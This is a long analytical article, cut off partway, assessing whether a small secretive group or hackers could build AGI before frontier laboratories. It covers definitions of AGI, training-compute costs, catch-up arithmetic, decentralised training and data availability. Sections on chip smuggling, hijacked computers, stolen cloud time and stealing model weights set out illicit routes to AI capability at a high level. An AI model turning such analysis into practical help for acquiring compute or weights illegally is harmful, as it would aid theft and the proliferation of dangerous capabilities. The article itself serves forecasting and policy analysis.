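# Could AGI come from a small secretive group or hackers rather than a frontier laboratory or a defence agency?

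## Who could build AGI, and what would they need?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, at least as well as a skilled person. Most forecasts concern when someone will build it rather than who will. The obvious candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which openly pursue AGI and train some of the most capable models in the world, and perhaps a government or two. A few researchers or hackers working in secret could conceivably build it too, if a clever enough idea removed the need for a vast data centre. How plausible that is depends on what the builders would need, and partly on what counts as AGI.

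Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori et al., *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Researchers have since proposed many tests for AGI but have not agreed on any.

### What counts as AGI

Whether someone has already built AGI depends on how it is defined. At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day look back on roughly this moment, and perhaps this model, as the creation of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If he is right, a company has already won the race to AGI. But Brockman gave no definition or test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. OpenAI's charter defines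 AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", though Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser presents that view alongside those of researchers who think today's systems still fall short of AGI.

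Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a stricter standard. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, split that into ten abilities worth 10% each, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the standard requires parity in every ability, so a system cannot make up for a gap in one with strength in another.

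Depending on the definition of AGI, the first to build it was OpenAI in 2026, whichever laboratory trained the early language models, or nobody yet. A small group can still be first only under a definition that no existing system meets.

Some definitions of AGI would almost automatically exclude a hidden group. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to a press report relayed by Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (a personal newsletter). A secret team could meet the charter's definition without revealing its system, but it would struggle to show that the system could earn $100 billion without finding some customers.

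Definitions of AGI also differ in how capable a system must be. The *Levels of AGI* framework from Google DeepMind, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises, grades systems against skilled adults: "Competent" means the 50th percentile across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. Burnell and colleagues instead compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, on ten mental faculties, and distinguish beating the median on all ten from reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. The definition at the top of this section is closest to "Competent", but covers nearly all tasks rather than most. With a lower threshold, AGI would arrive sooner, and who builds it would depend more on who already has the resources.

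Physical skill also causes confusion about what counts as AGI. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century conjecture, with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence (an intellect far beyond that of humans in virtually every domain) had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars. Clumsy robots don't count against AGI if AGI concerns intellectual work. LeCun also remarked that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. This is a stronger objection, because learning quickly from little experience is an intellectual ability.

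Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately included systems that lack many human abilities, such as one that speeds up science enormously by reading the literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. A small group might therefore build the first transformative AI before anyone built AGI. An AGI might also change very little if a secret group could run only a handful of copies, at least until the group obtained more computers or the method spread.

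### The candidates

Three kinds of actor could plausibly try to build AGI. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable models of its time in very large data centres. A state or defence programme uses public money and legal powers, and may do the work itself or hire companies, so these first two kinds sometimes overlap. A small group has between one and a few dozen people and at most tens of millions of dollars. Forecasters heavily favour companies. In a 2025 reading, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) stood at 76% for a for-profit developer and 15% for a government.

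The phrase "small secretive group" can describe a group that has few people, has little money, is clandestine, or operates outside the law. A group can have any one of these properties without the others. A clandestine group hides its existence, which is a much stronger kind of secrecy than keeping results confidential, as many companies do. "Hacker" is also ambiguous, since it can mean an inventive programmer or someone who breaks into other people's computers.

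| Actor | Few people | Little money | Hidden existence | Outside the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | No | No | No | No |
| Teenager with a laptop | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Neolab | Yes | No | No | No |
| Billionaire's unannounced team | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Self-funded team that tells nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criminal hacking crew | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classified national project | No | No | Yes | No |
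| Intelligence service's hacking unit | No | No | Yes | Yes, in the country it attacks |

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a 16-year-old high-school student who produced solutions to open problems in combinatorics with a custom AI pipeline that she ran from her laptop. This is impressive for one person, but it is far from building AGI, and her pipeline presumably relied on models that someone else had trained.

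A neolab is a young, well-funded research company whose founders left larger ones. It usually has little or no product. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised billions of dollars in its first year with a few dozen staff at most. It says little about its research, but everybody in the field knows it exists. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is by contrast the standard example of a large but secret project. It had well over 100,000 workers, and the US government hid its existence from the public until 1945.

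Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This is only weak evidence that criminals could build a more capable system than the ones they use.

The distinctions matter because each property can help a group in some ways and hurt it in others. A group with few people can keep a secret more easily. One with little money can't afford most hardware. Hiding makes it harder to recruit and scares off ordinary investors. A group that breaks the law can steal models and computing power, but doing so gives the police a reason to investigate.

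### How a present-day model is made

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs in which layers of simple calculating units pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection between units is called its weight. Nearly all of a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, are weights, so people often use the two words interchangeably. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, stored in a set of files. Anyone with those files, the software and suitable computers can run the model, so a company can give it away as a download and a thief would have reason to copy it.

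To build a model, developers and data workers first collect an immense quantity of text and other material, remove duplicates and junk, and put the rest into a standard form. Then, in pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passage after passage. After each wrong prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer a little more likely. Through this process the model learns grammar and a great deal about the world. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, states that pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

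The result is a base model, which developers then make useful through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The reward can come from human ratings or, for mathematics and programming, from automatically checking whether the answer is right or the code works.

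The next step is running the model, which engineers call inference, and it has become a major requirement. Reasoning systems use far more computing power per question because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also wrap models in software, known as scaffolding, that lets the models use tools, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps.

Four inputs go into all this: computing power, data, methods (the algorithms and the practical know-how) and people. Training compute is the usual measure of the first, and means the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. For pre-training there is a handy approximation:

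$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute, as do the experiments and failed runs that precede any successful one.

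The inputs can partly substitute for one another. A better method may reach the same performance with less computing power, and machine-generated data can replace some human labour. Even so, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is already several times the most money a small group could have under the definition above.

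The same source finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when a model runs, and less from making models larger. This both helps and hinders a small group. Post-training somebody else's model costs much less than pre-training one's own, but a system that performs best when it reasons at length needs many chips every time someone uses it.

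### Three ways to arrive

A small group could try to train a system from scratch, which means obtaining all four inputs itself. It could build on someone else's model. Or it could find a new method that needs far fewer resources than current ones. The following sections assess each approach in turn.

The group might build on an existing model by downloading an open-weight one, paying for access to a closed one, or stealing a model's weights. It might also use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Some researchers have distilled highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier.

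Scaffolding and further training don't have this limitation, at least in principle. According to the same assessment, some notable scientific results from AI owed less to the raw power of the latest models than to how researchers combined them with other components. A small group might conceivably add the last missing piece to a model that a laboratory had spent billions on. The group would then be the one in possession of AGI, though it is debatable whether the group or the laboratory should be credited with building it.

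The case for a new method rests on the idea that present methods are wasteful. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less than people have. If such a design exists and someone finds it, a large laboratory might lose most of its advantages. But Bach was describing what such a system would be like, which is much easier than explaining how to build it.

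A small group could build AGI first or reproduce it after someone else has, and arguments about small groups often shift between these two cases. The first group to build it would have no finished example to copy and no proof that its approach will work. A later group needs only to reproduce something that exists, probably with cheaper chips, and perhaps with published methods or a downloadable model to start from. The catch-up lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and when a poorer actor can reproduce or run it.

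If a team of ten matched a laboratory's model a year later for a hundredth of the cost, that would matter a great deal for how widely dangerous capabilities spread. But it would be very little evidence that the team could have got there first, especially if it learned from the laboratory's outputs. Catching up would suggest an ability to lead only if the lag were very short, since a follower a few weeks behind might overtake with one good idea of its own. The leaders also keep improving their models. By early December 2026, three months after the first Astra was released, thezvi, in *AI #197*, was already calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so a group that needed a year to match the September release would be matching a model that OpenAI had long since replaced.

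## How much computing power does frontier training take, and can a small group get it?

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train its 2025 model Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. That is about 25 times the $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At late-2026 rental prices, a small group at the top of its budget could just about pay for a training run the size of GPT-4's. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1 billion.

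### What the leaders use

Companies seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from what the companies do disclose. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B "high-precision" because it could use the model's parameter count and dataset size. For GPT-4 it used the hardware and the length of the training run, and it calls its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ($1.5 \times 10^{26}$) speculative. Where a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its Grok 4 figure depends largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. A twofold error would make little difference to whether a small group could get enough compute, because the group is behind by a much larger factor.

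There is less information about 2026 models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Companies have probably completed larger runs since Grok 4, because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, a run at the end of 2026 would use about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4.

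The leaders' hardware gives a rough check on this extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide uncertainty in each case. OpenAI devoted roughly half of its compute in 2025 to research and training. If it had used half of its year-end capacity for a single 100-day run, that run would have totalled about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. So a run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP would have been out of OpenAI's reach at the start of 2026 but may have been within reach by the end of the year, since the company committed to roughly tripling its spending on compute that year.

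The trend could also have broken. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 was an exception. The $5 \times 10^{27}$ figure for 2026 is therefore a guess, unlike the Grok 4 figure, which is an actual estimate.

All these numbers cover only the final run, which produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent over a year, and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. The rest of the money went on trial runs, machine-generated data, basic research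 and unreleased models.

These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose compute is especially uncertain.

Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. If followers do need fewer experiments, that helps a small group that wants to copy a model much more than one that wants to build AGI first.

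### What a hundred days of chips costs

An H100 can perform at most $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so real runs fall short of this. At 40% utilisation an H100 does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. There are $8.64 \times 10^{6}$ seconds in 100 days, so the number of chips needed to match Grok 4's training compute in that time is

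$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{(4 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6})} \approx 145{,}000$$

A group with 1,000 H100s would get about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in the same 100 days, which is about 145 times less.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.95 an hour for an H100 on 28 November 2026. The costs below are based on that price.

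| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group with 1,000 chips | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 1,000 | $7 million |
| Same size as GPT-4's | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 6,100 | $43 million |
| Same size as Grok 4's | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 145,000 | $1.0 billion |
| Ten times Grok 4's | $5 \times 10^{27}$ | 1.45 million | $10 billion |

The price depends on who is renting. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different data, so the difference doesn't measure a discount. A newcomer who had to pay the median advertised price would need about $8.5 million for the 1,000 chips.

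Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost $490 million, about half the figure in the table. Epoch assumed a lower rent, about $2 per chip-hour, and fewer chip-hours, 246 million compared with nearly 350 million in the calculation above. Epoch's chip-hours imply that xAI got around $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second out of each chip. At November's rent, 246 million chip-hours would cost about $730 million. Even the lowest of these estimates is more than a group with tens of millions of dollars could afford.

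The computing power in the GPT-4 row is easier for a small group to get. With $50 million it could rent as much as OpenAI used, and train a better model than GPT-4, because methods have improved since 2023. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, cost only "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. But a group that spent everything on one final run would have nothing left for experiments, or for a second attempt if the first failed. If it divided $50 million the way Z.ai or MiniMax did, it would have between $6 million and $11 million for the final run, enough to rent roughly 900 to 1,600 H100s for 100 days. The 1,000-chip example is therefore a fair picture of what a well-funded small group could manage.

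A group with 1,000 chips would need to train for about 40 years to match Grok 4's total training compute. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are already sub-optimal, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started early. Nine months on 1,000 chips would cost about $19 million and yield a little over $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than half of GPT-4's total.

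A small team with a few billion dollars could pay for a run as large as Grok 4's. But if it needed as many experiments as OpenAI did in 2024, its total computing bill would be around $10 billion.

### Scarcity, export rules and identity checks

Renting chips became more expensive in 2026, which is unusual because chips normally lose value as they age. Between January and October, rents rose by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, and memory chips are in short supply. By late November an H200 cost $6.88 an hour, more than twice as much as an H100, so a small group that mostly needs arithmetic would get better value from the H100.

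Shortages are worse for small buyers. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that large technology companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements, while startups and small cloud providers have less bargaining power. It puts the price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip that a group might put in its own office, at $16,000. The chip cost about $8,565 at launch in March 2025.

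However, Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves plenty of chips for others. An order for 1,000 H100s is tiny compared with the world's stock, which Epoch put at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. A legitimate customer with $7 million could probably find a supplier, though perhaps not immediately or at the best price. An order for 145,000 would be harder to fill, since it would take up about half of the largest data centre at that time.

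Export rules matter mainly to groups in the countries they target, since a group in the United States or Europe wouldn't need smugglers. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and EconoTimes reported in late November 2026 that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as Washington tightened those controls. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. An illegal trade of this size could easily supply 1,000 chips to a buyer who accepted the middlemen's mark-up and the risk of losing the goods.

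Identity checks cost little money but make renting harder for a group in hiding. A provider that rents out $7 million worth of chips will want a contract and a traceable payment, so the group would need at least a convincing front company. It could buy chips instead. An H100 sold for about $26,000 in 2025, according to the price Epoch AI uses, so 1,000 of them would cost $26 million before servers, networking and electricity. That is roughly a year's rent at November's price and about half of a $50 million budget. A room full of chips drawing close to a megawatt would also leave traces.

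### How long a follower needs

A small group that can't match a laboratory's training run today may be able to match the result later, because the same money buys more each year. Chips improve, and so does algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. A simple formula estimates the wait:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

Here $R$ is the compute the leader originally used divided by the compute the group can buy. The yearly gain $g$ is the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the yearly improvement in compute per dollar. After $t$ years the group can do $g^t$ times as much with the same money, so it catches up when $g^t = R$. If the group has 1,000 chips against Grok 4's 145,000, $R$ is about 150.

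Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold between 2023 and the end of 2025 grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. A common assumption that hardware improves by 1.4x a year is therefore reasonable but slightly cautious. Almost all of the growth came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar began roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

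Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ much more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to a 3x gain a year. Later work at Epoch combined many benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated about 6x a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has estimated 16x and 60x. MIRI's figures are for catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

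The table shows how many years a follower would need under each estimate, assuming hardware gains of 1.4x. An $R$ of 20 describes a group that spends about $50 million on a single run to match Grok 4. An $R$ of 1,500 describes a group with 1,000 chips that wants to match a model trained with ten times Grok 4's compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the estimate | R = 20 | R = 150 | R = 1,500 |
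|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 3.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 6x | Epoch | 1.4 years | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 16x | MIRI | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 60x | MIRI | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

For $R = 150$, the wait is three and a half years at the slowest estimated rate of efficiency improvement and just over one year at the fastest. If the 60x figure were right, a group with $7 million should have been able to train a model as good as Grok 4 from scratch by the autumn of 2026.

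Prices for running models give a rough cross-check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 5x to 10x a year, from hardware, algorithms and market forces combined. This is close to the combined gains of 4.2x and 8.4x in the first two rows. Epoch AI, however, found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level. Both findings concern running models rather than training them, so they don't show which row is right. I would give the slower rows more weight for a group that starts from scratch, because a measure of catch-up progress can include gains that followers made by training on stronger models' outputs.

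The assumption about hardware prices did not hold in 2026. H100 rents rose by 35%, so the same money rented less computing power in October than in January. If rents rose by 35% every year, the wait for $R = 150$ would grow from 3.5 years to more than six with efficiency gains of 3x, but only from 1.1 years to 1.3 with gains of 60x. A long chip shortage would therefore slow followers a lot only if algorithmic progress is fairly slow.

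The formula also assumes that improved methods reach the group and work equally well on a small budget. Laboratories keep some of their methods secret, and some improvements may help only very large models, either of which would lengthen the wait.

### Why catching up is different from being first

The formula measures the time needed to reach a fixed target, but the leaders keep moving, and they benefit from better methods too. Suppose that everyone learns of each improvement at the same time. The improvement then multiplies what the leader and the group can do by the same factor and leaves the gap between them unchanged. What remains is the growth in the compute each can use. A group with a constant budget gains about 1.4x a year from better chips, while the leaders' training runs grow by about 5x a year. After $t$ years, the gap is

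$$R \times \left(\frac{5}{1.4}\right)^{t}$$

A gap of 150 would grow to about 540 after one year and 1,900 after two. The group's models would improve quickly, and it might reproduce each of the leaders' old models with a shorter delay than the last, but it would fall further behind the leaders in building something new.

Suppose AGI requires a fixed amount of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for the quality of the methods. The leaders would reach that amount first, and the group would follow after the number of years in the table. Faster algorithmic progress would bring both dates forward and shorten the delay, but it wouldn't reverse their order.

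The order could reverse if the leaders stopped early, by choice or because a government made them. It could also reverse if the group found an improvement that it alone knew about. If $R$ is 150, the secret method would have to be about 150 times as efficient as the leaders' methods for the group to catch up, and the claim that AGI might need only a single gaming chip assumes an even larger advantage. Ordinary progress of 3x or even 60x a year is not evidence for such a secret, because most of it comes from improvements that many developers share.

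### Training over the internet

A small group might also avoid the cost of chips by persuading many people to lend theirs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies spreading a training run over several of their own data centres and communities training a model together over the internet. The second approach is the relevant one for a group without much money.

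The main obstacle is bandwidth. In ordinary training, each chip or cluster of chips processes its share of a batch of data and calculates a gradient, a long list of small corrections to the model's weights. The chips must then combine their gradients before any of them can start on the next batch. Inside a data centre they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Internet connections are about 100 to 1,000 times slower than the links in a data centre, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training.

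Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging one full set of corrections would take about eight days. Training requires about 235,000 such exchanges, so the whole run would take around 5,000 years. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the amount of data exchanged.

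Participants training a model together can communicate less by synchronising less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each participant trains an identical copy of the model alone for many steps. The participants then average the total changes to their weights, apply the average to the shared model and start again from there. With 500 steps between exchanges, communication falls 500-fold, and the researchers saw only a small loss in performance. But the loss grows with the number of participants, and going from one to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern held for 10,000 participants, they would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result.

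Participants can compress the corrections by rounding each number to fewer bits, sending only the largest numbers, or both. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using both methods to train the language model of that name over the internet. Participants divide the corrections into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs $64 \times 14 = 896$ bits instead of $4{,}096 \times 32 = 131{,}072$, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant keeps a running record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so small but persistent corrections are eventually sent.

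**Splitting the model.** DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the entire model, which rules out most home computers. Alternatively, each machine can hold a few of the model's layers and pass its results to the machine holding the next ones. This arrangement suits larger models because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data that machines have to send but quadruples the calculation, so they spend relatively less time waiting for the network. Pluralis also found a way to shrink the data passed between layers by up to 100 times, and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

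Most of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines generating these attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so they can keep working while the new weights are being sent. Prime Intellect, a startup, trained INTELLECT-2 this way, with more than 800 machines generating attempts. Those machines used about four times as much compute as the ones doing the training. The company returned to a centralised setup for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

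Epoch AI concludes that combining these techniques would probably make frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible. But developers have yet to test many of them together or at large scale, and most reduce performance somewhat.

### How large the decentralised runs are

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. One of them was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens, using about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown by about 20x a year since 2020, compared with about 5x for frontier runs. Epoch estimated that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubted that decentralised runs could keep growing that fast for long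 enough, and didn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

Covenant-72B came out in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the training took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. INTELLECT-1's technical report came out in December 2024, so compute grew roughly 5x a year between the two, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they are not evidence that the gap is closing.

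The engineering did improve a great deal. Lidin and colleagues had each participant compute for 20 minutes and then exchange corrections for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1 was 82%, with a model one-seventh the size. Covenant-72B also let anyone join without approval, so people might send in useless or copied work to collect the rewards. To guard against this, the organisers tested whether each contribution improved the model, and whether the improvement was greater on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with about 17 in an average round.

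The finished model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% and INTELLECT-1 only 32.7%. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, but it was trained on only about half as much data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the models also differ in their training recipes. The result is good evidence that training over the internet works, but it is less impressive as a route to AGI, because the model was comparable to one nearly three years old.

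Ordinary people also couldn't join the run with their home computers, because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips more powerful than the H100. The number of participants and the amount of text they processed per round imply that the whole network delivered about $7 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, as much as 170 H100s at 40% utilisation. A group that rented 1,000 H100s could repeat the run in two weeks for about $1 million. Decentralised training can help people with chips but little cash pool their hardware, though a small group with $7 million would do better to rent.

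Epoch AI estimates from two precedents that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. The first is Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, which simulates the movements of proteins for medical research and reached $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that size could carry out a training run of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the same as GPT-4's. The second is Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion worth of equipment and infrastructure. The same sum spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

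Neither precedent looks much like a small secretive group. Folding@home attracted volunteers by publicly asking for help with medical research. Bitcoin pays its miners, and their specialised machines can't train a neural network, so the comparison shows only how much equipment strangers will buy if a network rewards them. An AGI project would have to offer something equally attractive, and it couldn't recruit thousands of people without revealing that it exists. If it used DiLoCo or Covenant-72B's version of it, every participant would also hold a full copy of the model, though splitting the model between machines would avoid that.

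Large companies can use the same techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a single training run across a dozen sites that are thousands of kilometres apart and together draw 10 gigawatts. Better methods for training over long distances would let the leading companies do larger runs too.

### Hijacked computers and stolen cloud time

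Criminals could hijack computers instead of paying for computing power or asking volunteers for it. Folding@home is the biggest volunteer computing project ever. Hijacking as many computers as it had at its peak would give the criminals the arithmetic of about 6,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, which anybody could rent for 100 days for $43 million. But the hijacked machines would be less useful than rented H100s, because most would be home computers with slow connections and little memory, and owners would keep switching them off or removing the software. So hijacking on this scale would, at best, give a group with no money as much computing power as one with tens of millions of dollars.

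Stolen cloud time is more useful, because it can include dedicated AI chips with fast links between them. At November's price, $1 million of H100 time is about 340,000 chip-hours, or $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is enough to train another Covenant-72B. Matching Grok 4 would take a thousand thefts of that size, and the thieves would need to control about 145,000 chips at once for more than three months, during which the owners could not use them. A thief with that much access to a large company's systems would do better to copy the weights of a finished model.

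## Could a small group get the data, or start from somebody else's model?

A group with 1,000 H100s would run out of computing power before it ran out of free text. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens of English web pages that anyone can download. Training a 39-billion-parameter model on all of it once would take about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is everything the group's chips can do in 100 days. Post-training data is harder to get, because much of it has never been on the web. The group could avoid part of this problem by starting from somebody else's finished model.

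### What is free and what isn't

Most large public text collections come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008. RedPajama-V2, which the company Together AI released in 2023, has about 30 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, and the DataComp-LM research project offers a nearly unfiltered pool of 240 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used about as many for DeepSeek-V3. So a small group can get as much text as leading developers used in 2024. Laboratories filter their text with unpublished methods, so their models may learn more from each token. But a small group can do some filtering too, for instance by having an open-weight model grade the pages and throwing out the worst.

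Books are longer and better edited than most web pages. Harvard's library has released nearly a million out-of-copyright books, about 242 billion tokens, but they include few modern textbooks. Laboratories can buy and scan newer books or pay for licences. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, several times a small group's budget.

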